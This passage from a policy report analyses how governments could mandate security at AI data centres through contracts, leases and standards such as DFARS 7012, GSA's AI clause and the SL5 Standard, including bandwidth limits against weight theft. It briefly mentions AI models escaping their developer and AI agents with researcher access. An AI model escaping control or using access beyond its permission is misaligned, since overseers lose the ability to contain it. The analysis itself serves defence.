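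Yet the start-up's weights would be just as useful to a thief as a defence contractor's. Contract mandates cover companies based on who their customers are, although the harm from a theft depends on what the model can do. Only a sector law, or export control of the model itself, would reach this developer directly.

#### A defence model beside commercial ones

A cloud company that hosts a model for the Army is clearly a covered entity, but it is less clear how much of its business the rule covers. Section 1513 favours narrow requirements fitted to the covered technology, so the company could put the Army's model in a separate, well-guarded part of the site and leave the rest unchanged. Cloud companies already sell separate regions to government customers. This approach is cheap, and it works as long as no copy of the model exists elsewhere.

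If the Army uses the same commercial frontier model as everyone else, identical weights are also running at the developer's ordinary sites, and a thief will go to whichever copy is easiest to steal. Protecting the Army's copy would therefore not keep the weights out of foreign hands, though it would still stop someone from tampering with the answers that soldiers receive.

The definition of covered technology arguably solves this. It includes the model weights of any system the Department has acquired, and it doesn't limit them to the copy on the Department's servers. Even if the Army had an adapted version, the general model that the developer adapted would be a component "involved in the development" of that version. On this reading, a developer that sold one model to the Pentagon would have to protect it at every site. Developers' lawyers would answer that a subscription isn't an acquisition,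 and that rules that apply to a model in every commercial data centre aren't "narrowly tailored".

The Department will have to choose between the narrow and broad readings when it writes the framework. The narrow reading is enough if the Department wants only reliable AI for soldiers, but it needs the broad one if it also wants to stop the theft of frontier models. Congress seems to have wanted both, since it listed theft among the risks and told the Department to put the models most attractive to attackers first.

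#### Giving up the contract

The broad reading gives a developer more reason to give up the contract. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defence contract earns a developer 50 a year before security costs. The narrow reading requires it to protect only one separate copy of the model, which costs 20 a year, so it keeps the contract and earns 30. Protecting every copy, as the broad reading requires, costs 80 a year. The developer would lose 30 by staying, so it leaves. The Army then has no model, and the weights are no safer than before.

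A contract can't impose security that costs more than the contract is worth to the company. For frontier developers, that limit may be low. The $200 million in OpenAI's agreement was the most the Department might pay, not profit, and it would equal 4% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion a year. Some developers might stay anyway for the prestige or to keep on good terms with the government, but those motives are a weak basis for a rule meant to stop foreign spies.

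The government can give a developer more to lose by putting the same security clause in every federal agency's contracts. If the developer stood to lose a profit of 120 instead of 50, it would stay even under the broad reading. Flow-down clauses also help, because a developer that gives up its own contract may still want to sell to the Pentagon's other suppliers. But few companies make frontier models, and an agency that depends on one of them may waive the clause rather than lose the supplier.

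A mandate is harder to escape when it comes through a lease, an export licence or a sector law than through a contract. A tenant that gives up its lease has to leave its building behind. A foreign buyer that refuses a licence condition has to use chips from another country, though this matters less as those chips improve. Under a sector law, the developer in the example would have to spend 80 a year on security with or without the government contract, so it would do better to keep the contract and the 50 that comes with it.

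## What the security standard must require

Whichever route a government takes, its mandate must tell companies what to do. The quickest option would be to cite a standard that data centres already follow. The think tank IFP (2025) advised the US government to make federal help for AI infrastructure conditional on security, and to adapt existing standards for the most advanced sites. Its examples included CMMC Level 3, the top tier of the Pentagon's scheme for contractors, and FedRAMP High, the strictest baseline for cloud services that hold unclassified federal data. Companies have staff who know these standards, and assessors know how to check compliance. But the standards were written for ordinary computer systems, so most of the work is in adapting them to advanced AI sites.

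### Six gaps in the ordinary standards

The Foundation for American Innovation compared the most widely used standards with the needs of a data centre that has a single owner and a single tenant and trains frontier models. The standards included the international ISO/IEC 27001 and NIST's SP 800-53, a large catalogue of controls (individual security measures, such as making two people approve an action). Many of these controls are still necessary at an AI site, but the Foundation argues that the standards rest on assumptions that don't hold inside a training cluster. It found six gaps.

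Ordinary standards rely on the operator being able to inspect traffic as it crosses between parts of the network, but the fast links between AI chips have no inspection points. The standard should therefore require each chip to prove its identity to the others before exchanging data, and to encrypt what it sends so that an eavesdropper can't use it. The operator can then concentrate on the boundary of the cluster, where much less data needs to pass.

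The management network is dangerous because of the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on a server's main circuit board. It works independently of the server's operating system and can bypass many of the usual protections. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft NIST publication, reports flaws in these controllers that leak login details or give an outsider full remote access. The Foundation wants operators to treat the management network as "Tier-0", a label for systems from which an intruder could take over everything else. Operators would have to keep it separate from other networks, tightly restrict access and monitor it wherever possible.

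Malicious firmware is hard to remove because it sits beneath the operating system. It can survive a full wipe and reinstall, the usual response to a break-in. The best control is a chip that checks firmware for the manufacturer's digital signature and blocks unsigned code, even when an intruder controls the rest of the server. The operator still has to trust the manufacturer, which it can seldom replace.

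Existing standards also lack adequate rules on who may access the checkpoints saved during a model's training and how operators should detect tampering. The Foundation recommends giving the systems that store these checkpoints the same protection as an administrator's account. A digital signature on each checkpoint would reveal any changes.

The volume of traffic makes intrusions hard to detect, and an operator that suspects one may hesitate to stop a training run because every idle hour is expensive. Some limits therefore have to work even if nobody notices the attack. Companies also need a playbook that settles in advance who may stop a run and on what evidence. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers part of this. (A September executive order told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) But its ten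 voluntary practices are for incidents in which an AI system acts without instructions from anyone, including an attacker, so companies need a different playbook for theft by a foreign spy.

The sixth gap is weak protection against emanations, the faint radio signals and changes in power use that working electronics produce. A skilled attacker nearby can extract information from them, yet data-centre standards rarely require much protection outside classified buildings. The remedy is to shield the room or the racks and to filter the power supply. These measures are expensive and mainly useful against the most capable states.

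### Three candidate texts

NIST could close many of these gaps with an overlay, which leaves a standard in place and adds guidance or fills in its blanks. SP 800-53 has many blanks. Its control on dual authorisation, for example, requires two people to approve certain actions but lets each organisation decide which actions, so a company could comply while letting one person copy model weights. An overlay can specify that copying model weights requires two people's approval.

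NIST is slowly writing overlays for AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned subjects, such as AI agents and controls for AI developers, but none is specifically about data centres. The only overlay text available is an annotated outline from January 2026 about predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify. NIST also says organisations may borrow "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they like. DoD (2025), a guide for Department of Defense systems, likewise lets those responsible for each system choose which AI-related controls are appropriate and feasible. A mandate that cites such a text must therefore specify which controls are required, or each company will choose its own obligations.

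The second candidate is Guo and Tomlinson's draft, NIST SP 800-239. It divides the computing side of a data centre into four zones: computing, data storage, management, and an access zone that deals with users and outside networks. Guo and Tomlinson compare each zone with its equivalent in a scientific supercomputer and list the threats that AI adds. For example, when a model is trained across several sites, an attacker can tap the long connections between them. They suggest measures such as continuously checking every user and device and requiring a person to approve a model before it goes into service.

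The NIST draft gives a useful overview but is too general to enforce. An assessor can't measure whether a company has "rigorously monitored" its gateway. Guo and Tomlinson also leave out the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and staff, which a related project will cover. NIST took comments on the draft until 25 September 2026. The law firm Wiley warns in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that NIST's voluntary publications often become contract requirements. Wiley also points out that the draft describes security as a shared responsibility but puts most of the duties on operators. A rule that bound only operators would place no duties on the developer.

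The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is by far the most specific of the three. A non-profit task force published version 0.1 in March 2026, with contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. It is an overlay on SP 800-53, with 43 controls in 10 families. The task force defines the attacker as an institution with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public, and who spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation.

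### How the SL5 Standard works

The standard requires two layers. The outer one is a network with no connection to the outside world, where a developer's staff and its AI systems do their research. Inside it are "weight enclaves", the only places where computers may work directly with the weights of protected models. Every program must pass tests and be digitally signed before it runs in an enclave, and nobody can write and run code there interactively. Experiments that don't need the weights run outside the enclaves, so researchers can still try out new code quickly.

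The most important control is a physical limit on how much data can leave an enclave each second. It works even if an intruder has defeated every other defence, because model weights are so much larger than the answers a model gives. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and a thief can use the whole outgoing connection:

| Outgoing limit per second | Time to copy the weights |
|---|---|
| 100 gigabits | Under 3 minutes |
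| 1 gigabit | About 4½ hours |
| 10 megabits | About 19 days |
| 1 megabit | About 6 months |

A connection of one megabit per second carries roughly 30,000 tokens of text a second, at four bytes per token. That might be enough for a research team but not for a popular public service. A thief who could use only a tenth of the connection without being noticed would need about five years to copy the weights, by which time the model might be worthless. The thief could shorten that time by compressing the weights first. The task force hasn't yet settled on specific limits. A bandwidth limit also doesn't stop distillation, in which someone asks a model many questions and trains a cheaper imitation on the answers.

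Each enclave must be inside a single building. Larger transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted disks, which may make training across several sites impossible. Guo and Tomlinson describe Microsoft building widely separated data centres that train models together over dedicated fibre, so this restriction could be very unpopular.

The building rules come from the ones American intelligence agencies use for rooms where staff handle secret material. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a complete enclosure, normally without windows. People enter through two interlocking doors and may not bring in wireless devices. Racks that hold protected weights need shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power.

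The standard sets five levels of sensitivity for staff, from ordinary office access to custody of the weights. All employees complete a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. Those at the two highest levels also face interviews, as do their referees. Only people at the top level may enter the most protected areas without an escort, and two authorised people must always be present.

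The task force began with the measures that take years to put in place, so that a laboratory could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. To switch that quickly, it must already have the right building, vetted staff and suitable chips. Chip designers have to include security features before they send a design to the factory. According to the task force, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on a server's main processor for some of this protection, and the commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

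The task force is unsure whether private vetting can be good enough without government help, or whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand an attack by a state. It also doubts whether a company's own security chief can credibly certify its buildings, and whether privacy law in California and Illinois allows the staff monitoring it wants. Nobody can reliably detect training data that a skilled attacker has poisoned, so the standard requires companies to quarantine and screen outside data while research continues.

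RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic, but only about sites that run finished models. It concludes that companies could already build sites that protect these models from advanced states, using proven technology such as strict partitioning and one-way data links. RAND recommends such sites for national security and emergency response. Even if RAND is right, training sites are harder to protect because researchers keep changing the code and moving data. Requiring SL5 at every site would also prevent developers from serving the public from any of them, since the standard bans outside connections. The standard suits a developer that uses its best model mainly for its own research, which is the main case the task force considered.

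### The minimum content

None of the three texts is ready to become law. A mandate needs at least seven things, and the texts cover them unevenly.

| Content | SP 800-53 with AI overlays | Draft SP 800-239 | SL5 Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named assets | Planned | In general terms | Yes, but each company designates its models |
| Named attacker | No | No | Yes |
| Physical and network separation | General controls with blanks | Network only | Yes |
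| Hardware origin | General controls | Threats only | Testing, inspection and supplier checks |
| Insider controls | General controls | Threats and a few measures | Yes |
| Recovery after an outage | General controls | Yes, for AI workloads | Left to other standards |
| Updating | NIST revises the catalogue | Not yet final | Promised, without a timetable |

For each item, the government must choose between a performance standard and a prescriptive one. Gekker and colleagues argue that requirements should be based on what can be measured, such as how quickly a monitoring system raises an alarm and how often it is wrong. They warn against vague requirements, such as telling companies to "adequately protect" their weights. FERC's rule for substations had this problem because it never defined adequate protection.

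The standard should specify which assets companies must protect, including finished weights, checkpoints, training data, unpublished research code and the keys that decrypt them. The SL5 Standard lets each company decide which models need protection. That is reasonable in a voluntary standard, but under a mandate a company could avoid the requirements by designating no models. The law should set the criteria for which models need protection, preferably based on what the models can do.

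Naming the attacker makes the rest of the standard a performance standard, because companies then know how good their defences must be. RAND's security levels can be used to describe the attacker. No assessor can hire 1,000 experts for several years to test a site against SL5, so the standard must require a few specific measures in place of that test. Officials should help choose these measures, because public reports reveal only a fraction of the attacks that intelligence agencies and large companies see.

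Network separation suits a performance standard unusually well. The rule could require that copying the weights out through all network connections combined take at least a certain number of days. That number should depend on how long the weights will be worth stealing. Companies could comply with a slower connection, fewer connections or a different design. Physical separation needs more prescriptive rules, because builders must know what to build before anyone can test the result. But testers can measure shielding, so the rule needn't name a material.

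Hardware origin is the hardest requirement to word. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that AI data centres still depend on some parts made in China. A ban on parts from certain countries is easy to check, but a part from an approved country can still contain a hidden flaw. The alternative is to test parts, for example by X-raying samples and checking that chips reject unsigned firmware. Tests can miss a well-hidden flaw, and they come too late to influence the design. At a minimum, the standard should require a record of who made each critical part and tests on samples before use. It could later ban parts from certain countries if buyers can get them elsewhere. Where they can't, adding a second device from another supplier sometimes helps. For example, the SL5 Standard requires two encryption devices in series, from different makers, on every link between sites.

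Insider controls should be mostly prescriptive because nobody can measure loyalty. The most useful rule is that no single person can copy, move or delete the weights. It protects against bribery, blackmail and honest mistakes, and doesn't depend on predicting who will become disloyal. Vetting is weaker when companies do it alone. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked government-supported vetting among the ten most cost-effective priorities in AI security. AI agents also need limits, since an agent with a researcher's access can do much of what the researcher can. The SL5 task force recognises this risk but has left measures against it to a later version. That omission looks more serious after OpenAI's models escaped in July.

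Recovery can conflict with secrecy. Guo and Tomlinson note that hardware in the largest clusters fails daily and sometimes hourly, so operators need frequent checkpoints, and every extra copy must also be guarded. A mandate could set a maximum time for restarting from a checkpoint that the operator has verified, and let the operator choose the method. One useful method is to recompute only the work that a failed machine lost, which avoids reloading the whole model. The mandate must require that backups have the same protection as the original and that security devices block traffic when they break. Operators will want spare devices, because a faulty encryption device could otherwise halt a training run worth millions.

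Finally, the mandate needs a way to change. Citing a particular edition of a standard would soon leave it out of date, while citing whatever edition is current would let the people who write the standard change the law without anyone else's approval. A sensible compromise is to put the assets, the attacker and the required results in the rule itself, and the detailed measures in an annex that an agency reviews every year after consultation. New building requirements should apply only to sites where construction starts after the change, unless the danger is severe. Someone also has to be responsible for this work, and the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) observes that no federal agency has the job of analysing new risks to data centres.

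### Proportionality

A security requirement is proportionate if its burden is reasonable for the risk it removes and no lighter measure would remove about as much risk. An expensive requirement may be proportionate, such as a shielded building for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Even a modest paperwork duty is disproportionate for a site with nothing worth stealing. Proportionate requirements also need not be the same for everyone. RAND warns that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and create barriers for small firms. If a small firm has a dangerous model, however, government help with the cost would be better than an exemption.

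The idea is most useful for deciding where strict rules should stop. A data centre that runs a bank's fraud checks needs ordinary data-centre security. A small cloud company that hosts a copy of a frontier model needs two-person control, a protected management network and a limit on outgoing data, but probably not a windowless building, which would cost more than the company is worth. A laboratory whose AI does most of its research is the plausible candidate for SL5. Even there, the weight enclaves are proportionate because the harshest restrictions apply only to computers that handle the weights.

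A rule for the whole sector should weigh costs against benefits, as Section 1513 requires for defence, and use figures that outsiders can challenge.

### A break-even example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that extra security costs a developer $100 million a year and that a theft of its weights would cost it $5 billion. The security pays for itself if

*cut in the yearly chance of theft > yearly cost ÷ loss from a theft*

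Here the break-even reduction is $100 million ÷ $5 billion, or two percentage points. Cutting the yearly chance from 5% to 2% would be worthwhile, but cutting it from 5% to 4% would not. If the chance is already only 1%, the measure can't be worth its cost even if it works perfectly. Mueller and Stewart used the same kind of calculation to criticise spending after 9/11.

The result depends on the accuracy of the figures, and this calculation leaves out two large losses. It counts the developer's own loss but not the harm to others if a thief used the model for cyberattacks, for example on hospitals or banks. It also leaves out the cost of delay. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre a year late would cost more than $500 million over its lifetime, or about $50 million a year if spread over ten years without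 interest.

| Case | Yearly cost | Loss from a theft | Cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own figures | $100 million | $5 billion | 2 points |
| Others lose a further $20 billion | $100 million | $25 billion | 0.4 points |
| One-year delay at a 100 MW site | $150 million | $5 billion | 3 points |
| Both | $150 million | $25 billion | 0.6 points |
| One-year delay at a 1,000 MW site | $600 million | $5 billion | 12 points |

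In the second row, a cut of one percentage point would not repay the developer, but society would gain more than twice what the security costs. The last row assumes that the cost of delay grows in line with the size of the site. On that assumption, a year's delay at a very large campus could cost far more than the security measures, so governments should announce building requirements early.

Officials should also do the calculation for the whole package of measures, because doing it for one measure at a time can mislead them. Suppose a thief can either send the weights out over the network or bribe an engineer to carry them out on a disk. Limiting the network alone may barely change the chance of theft, because the thief will bribe the engineer. Searching staff at the door may achieve equally little on its own, because the thief will use the network. Each measure then fails the test alone,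 though the two together might easily pass it.

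## The contract terms that bind a buyer of compute

Even a good security standard can fail if the contract that cites it names the wrong edition, covers the wrong computers or binds a company that doesn't control the equipment. Section 1513 leaves the Defense Department to draft these contract terms, and officials who put security conditions into a lease or an export licence must do the same drafting.

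Defence contractors have worked for years under one such clause, DFARS 252.204-7012 ("DFARS 7012"). Its standard text, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), contains many of the terms a compute contract needs. But the clause is meant to protect sensitive military information, so its terms don't always suit model weights.

### The edition of the standard

DFARS 7012 requires contractors to follow the edition of NIST SP 800-171 in effect when the government invites bids. A bidder therefore knows what it is agreeing to, and a later edition doesn't change the contract. But NIST can raise the requirements for later bidders without the Defense Department's agreement. When NIST published Revision 3 in May 2024, the Department kept its contractors on Revision 2.

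The Defense Department used class deviations, which change a standard clause for a whole group of contracts before formal rulemaking, to hold contractors to Revision 2. The Department of War's *Class Deviation* (2026), issued in July under the Defense Department's new name, writes Revision 2 into the clause. But it leaves unchanged a companion provision in which bidders promise to follow whichever revision is in effect when the government invites bids. Read literally, the two terms could let a company promise Revision 3 in its bid and owe only Revision 2 under the contract. A compute contract should name one revision throughout and set a deadline for adopting the next.

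### Assets and sites

DFARS 7012 covers unclassified computer systems, run by or for a contractor, that handle "covered defense information". This means technical information with a military or space use, and other sensitive information on an official list, if it relates to the contract. The rule works well for blueprints because the duty applies to each such system they are moved to.

A commercial model's weights probably fall outside the definition, because the developer trained the model for all its customers and the model has no specifically military use. If the Army uploads repair manuals to such a model, the clause covers the servers that process the manuals, but not the developer's training cluster, which holds the same weights and no manuals.

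A compute contract should cover every system that stores or runs the named weights, including backups, and require notice before a copy moves to a new site. A list of covered sites by address would include the training cluster but miss the next site the developer rents.

### Flow-down

DFARS 7012 requires the contractor to include the clause, unaltered, in subcontracts that involve covered defence information or that supply logistics critical to a military operation. The Department explained in the Federal Register (2016) that the contractor needs to pass the clause down only when the subcontractor needs the information, and that an unsure contractor may ask the contracting officer, the official in charge of the contract. A caterer, for example, does not have to implement the 110 cybersecurity requirements. But the contractor makes the first decision about which subcontracts qualify, and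 it has a reason to read the rule narrowly because suppliers charge more for extra duties.

A contractor that stores covered information with a cloud company must make sure the company meets the equivalent of FedRAMP Moderate, the baseline below FedRAMP High, and accepts the clause's duties on incidents and investigations.

Each supplier should get the security duties that match what it controls. In a data centre, the landlord controls the doors and the server builder installs the firmware, but neither might ever handle a customer's data. A flow-down that applies only to suppliers that handle data would miss them both. Copying the whole security clause into their contracts wouldn't help much either, because a landlord can't manage user accounts on computers it doesn't run.

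### Incident notice

A contractor must report a cyber incident to the Department within 72 hours of discovering it. Subcontractors also report directly to the Department, then give the contractor the report number. Direct reporting keeps the deadlines from adding up. If each company instead had 72 hours to tell its own customer, a report of a break-in could take nine days to pass from landlord to cloud company to developer to agency. In that time, a thief with a 10-megabit-per-second connection could copy almost half of a two-terabyte model.

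DFARS 7012 defines a cyber incident as actions "taken through the use of computer networks" that compromise information or have an actual or potential adverse effect on a system. Including potential effects is useful because it covers near misses. The limit to computer networks is a problem because it excludes a burglar who steals a disk, and may exclude an engineer who leaves with a copy of the weights. A compute contract should require a report of any unauthorised access to the weights, by whatever route, and of any tampering with the hardware.

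The contractor must also preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days after its report, so that the Department can decide whether to investigate.

### Access for inspection

DFARS 7012 lets the Department demand access to any further information or equipment it needs for a forensic analysis after an incident, but it gives the Department no general right to inspect beforehand.

An access clause is ineffective if the company that grants access doesn't own the equipment. DFARS 7012 addresses this for cloud companies by requiring the contractor to get their agreement, but it has no similar requirement for landlords. An agency that wants to see the hall where a model runs needs a right of entry in the lease as well as in its own contract. The lease should also specify who may enter, how much notice they must give and what they may copy, because the cloud company's other customers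 will reasonably object to strangers near their data.

### The origin of hardware

Section 889 of the defence law for fiscal year 2019 bars federal agencies from buying certain telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A second ban, which took effect on 13 August 2020, prohibits them from contracting with a company that uses such equipment as a "substantial or essential component of any system" (rule reproduced by Justia, 2020). So an AI developer could lose a contract because of Huawei switches that have nothing to do with the model it sells. The second ban also covers using a service that depends on the equipment, so renting doesn't avoid it. It binds only the main contractor, not subcontractors.

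The FAR Council's proposed rule, *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026), would write Section 5949 of the defence law for fiscal year 2023 into federal contracts from 23 December 2027. Agencies could then no longer buy electronics or IT services that include chips from SMIC, which makes processors, or from the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. It was unclear at first whether the ban would extend to chips that contractors only use themselves, according to National Law Review's *Decoupling Chinese Chips*. The proposed rule covers what contractors supply to the government, so it is narrower than Section 889 in that respect.

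Under the proposed rule, a bidder would certify, after a "reasonable inquiry", that its products contain no banned chips. A bidder that didn't know would ask its suppliers to inquire and certify in turn. Nobody would have to commission an audit, and a company acting in good faith could rely on a supplier's certificate unless it had reason to doubt it. Contractors would have to include the clause in every subcontract for electronics. A contractor that found a banned chip would have 72 hours to report it, although the law allows up to 60 days. The Council estimates the total cost at $530 million in the first year and about $150 million a year thereafter.

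This system costs much less than testing every server, but if a supplier at the bottom of the chain certifies its parts carelessly, the error can pass all the way up even though everyone acts in good faith. The rule also exempts equipment that a contractor acquired before the ban, and its spare parts. A cloud company that filled a hall with servers in November 2027 could offer them to agencies for as long as they ran. Some exemption is reasonable because replacing working machines is expensive, but announcing the start date years ahead gives companies time to stock up on equipment before it is banned.

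### Duties at exit

When a developer stops renting chips, copies of its weights may remain on the cloud company's disks, in its backups and on broken drives waiting to go back to the manufacturer. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts for other federal agencies to use. The first draft of its AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required contractors to delete the government's data from all their systems, including backups, and certify the deletion in writing. They would also have had to delete any model they had customised for the government, but not the underlying commercial model.

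A contractor's duty to delete data can conflict with its duty to preserve evidence. If it reports an incident on 1 June and its contract ends on 30 June, it must keep the evidence until at least 30 August, but the deletion clause requires it to erase everything when the contract ends. GSA's draft let the government give other written instructions, which solves the problem only if an official remembers to give them.

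If the cloud company goes bankrupt, its servers may pass to lenders who never agreed to delete the developer's model weights. The developer is safest if it encrypts the weights and keeps the keys itself, because it can then make every leftover copy unreadable by destroying the keys.

### Who pays when the standard tightens

GSA's first draft would have required contractors to implement, "to the maximum extent possible", any directives on AI that the White House budget office issued during the contract, and it didn't provide for extra payment. A contractor can't price a duty that nobody has written yet, so it will either add a large margin or risk bearing the cost itself.

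In a hypothetical example, a new edition of a standard requires equipment costing $1,000 for each of 20,000 rented chips, or $20 million in all. The agency uses 400 of the chips. Charging it the whole sum would be unfair, since its proportionate share is $400,000, but someone must still pay the other $19.6 million. If the contracts don't cover the upgrade, the cloud company can refuse to make it until they come up for renewal. A workable term would make one party pay up to a fixed amount each year, split anything above that, and let either side leave if the cost passed a second, higher limit.

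Loosening a standard also has drawbacks. The July class deviation told contracting officers to remove the suspended CMMC requirements from existing contracts. Companies that had already paid for an outside assessment now compete with companies that waited. More companies may wait the next time the Department announces a deadline.

### GSA's AI clause

GSA published the first draft of the clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, on 6 March 2026. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) pointed out that it would override the seller's own commercial terms. Contractors would have had to take "reasonable" measures to protect government data, but the draft named no standard to define "reasonable". They would also have had to keep the data separate from other customers' data, stop staff from reading it unless strictly necessary, and report incidents within 72 hours, with daily updates.

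Within 30 days of winning the contract, vendors had to disclose every AI system they used, and they had to give 30 days' notice before adding a new provider. The government could use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose", and the AI could not refuse a request on the basis of the vendor's discretionary policies. Vendors could not train models on government data.

The law blog Subject to Inquiry warned that vendors might have to re-engineer their systems to keep government data separate and out of training. GSA issued a narrower draft in June, but Will reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and a requirement to follow "unbiased AI principles". Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia argued that obligations should attach to the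 data, regardless of who made the model.

GSA issued the final text at the end of September. Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) and Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) describe the changes:

| Subject | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Any AI system used for the contract | Language models that the government buys and that handle its data |
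| Suppliers covered | Any provider of the AI | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| "Unbiased AI principles" | Required | Mostly gone; "reasonable efforts" to be accurate |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Limits remain, but contractors needn't pass them down to makers of fully open models |
| Government may suspend use | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Vendor's liability for decommissioning costs | "Reasonable" costs | At most 25% of the order |

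The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a class deviation, and contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. Formal rulemaking is still to come. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement specialist at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" to the removal of most of the bias language (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, said parts of the clause could still keep technology companies out of the government market.

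The final clause does mandate security, but only for the government's data. A vendor could comply fully and still leave the weights of its commercial model poorly guarded.

### Security terms and use terms

A security term makes it harder for an outsider or a disloyal employee to steal, alter or disable something, while a use term sets what the customer may do with the product. The two often appear in the same document, as in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026.

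Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that Trump's national security memorandum on AI directs agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres against foreign adversaries. The memorandum also orders agencies to terminate contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). A single refusal may not be enough to trigger termination, since a version of the same alert on Mondaq gives the test as a "pattern of conduct". CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that many see the termination order as a response to the Pentagon's legal battle with Anthropic.

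The order to terminate contracts supports a term on how the government may use a model. The government's concern is reasonable, because an army that plans around a model needs to know that the supplier won't restrict its use during an operation. But a term on use doesn't make the model harder to steal.

Officials can also use security powers in a dispute over how AI may be used. The Pentagon removed Anthropic from its supply chain, and a federal appeals court backed the decision on a broad reading of a supply-chain security law, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. When one contract contains both use terms and security terms, a developer that rejects the use terms is not bound by the security terms either. An agency that cares most about preventing theft should therefore be careful about adding other demands.

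### One requirement through a chain of contracts

Suppose the Army buys access to a model from a developer and uploads its repair manuals, which count as covered defence information. The developer runs the model on 20,000 chips rented from a cloud company. The cloud company leases the data hall from a landlord and buys the servers from a builder. The Army's contract with the developer contains DFARS 7012, with its 72-hour reporting rule.

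Under DFARS 7012, the developer must report incidents because it is the contractor. It must also make the cloud company accept the same duty, because the cloud company stores the manuals. The landlord supplies space, power and cooling but never handles the manuals, so the rule doesn't cover it, and it doesn't have to tell the Army if it finds a forced door. The builder isn't covered either, because it sold the servers before they held any manuals. The rule doesn't require it to tell anyone if it later learns that someone tampered with the servers' firmware.

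The proposed chip ban would go further down the same chain, because it depends on supplying electronics and not on handling information.

| Company | 72-hour incident report | Proposed ban on certain Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Must report | Must certify |
| Cloud company | Must report | Must certify |
| Landlord | No duty | No duty, unless it supplies electronics |
| Server builder | No duty | Must certify if the cloud company doesn't know where the chips came from |

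The reporting rule therefore does not cover the two companies most likely to notice a burglary or tampered firmware first. The cloud company could require them to report incidents by adding that duty to its lease and its purchase orders. But it has little reason to, because its own 72-hour deadline starts only when it discovers an incident. So the Army would have to require those terms in its contract with the developer, and the developer would have to get the cloud company to agree to them.

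### Who can insist

A developer that rents 20,000 chips can probably get a security clause, but a start-up that wants 64 will have to accept the cloud company's standard contract, especially when chips are scarce. The cloud company has similarly little leverage over the few firms that make AI chips. Each company can therefore demand the least security for the equipment that is hardest for it to inspect.

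Agencies have the same problem with developers they depend on. NSPM-11 allows a waiver of its order to terminate contracts. Breaking Defense describes Anthropic's Mythos, which the National Security Agency uses, as the permitted exception.

The argument for relying on government purchasing is that a large buyer can change what sellers offer to everyone. The FAR Council expects most suppliers to check all the electronics they might sell to the government in a single review, rather than for each bid. Some suppliers would also have to tell private customers about banned chips, so those customers would learn more about their hardware without having to negotiate for the information.

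The objection is that AI companies earn far more from private customers, as the modest size of OpenAI's defence agreement suggests. GSA's experience partly supports this objection. The agency narrowed its clause twice after vendors complained, but most concessions in the final text concerned scope, liability and political bias rather than how well vendors must protect the data.

Government purchasing probably works best where selling one version to everyone is cheaper than making two. A chip that rejects unsigned firmware is a good example, because a chip maker won't want a separate design for the Army. But a shielded hall or a team of vetted guards is easy to provide for one customer and withhold from the rest. The government may also have more influence over cloud companies than over developers, because the big cloud companies sell storage and computing to agencies across the government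 and have more to lose than a single AI contract.

### The payment-card standard

Private companies can create something close to a security mandate without a law. In December 2004, Visa, Mastercard and other card networks issued a common set of rules for protecting card numbers, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. The networks bind the banks that process card payments, and the banks put the standard into their contracts with shops. Shops must get written commitments from service providers that handle card data for them. The networks can fine a bank, which usually passes the fine on to the shop. A shop that refuses to comply can lose the ability to take cards, which few can do without.

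The card standard handles two of the harder terms well, matching the assessment to the merchant's size and giving companies time to meet new requirements. The largest merchants need a yearly outside assessment, while most small ones fill in a questionnaire. When the standard tightened in March 2022, companies had two years to switch to the new edition and three to meet most of its new requirements. Laws requiring compliance came after the standard itself, and only in some places. Nevada, for example, required businesses that accept cards to comply.

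The standard hasn't stopped large thefts. In 2013, hackers stole about 40 million card numbers from the retailer Target, weeks after an assessor certified it as compliant. They got in through a refrigeration contractor, the kind of supplier that a flow-down would miss if it covered only suppliers that handle data.

Copying this model for AI compute would require a company that everyone depends on and that loses money when security fails. Everyone in card payments depended on the card networks, whose member banks bore much of the cost of fraud. AI companies depend on Nvidia in the same way, but Nvidia doesn't lose money when a customer's model weights are stolen. The leading developers do, and together they rent enough chips to impose a common clause on cloud companies, if they can agree on one without breaking competition law. Even then, they would pay only for the security that protects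 their own business.

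## How compliance is checked and breaches are punished

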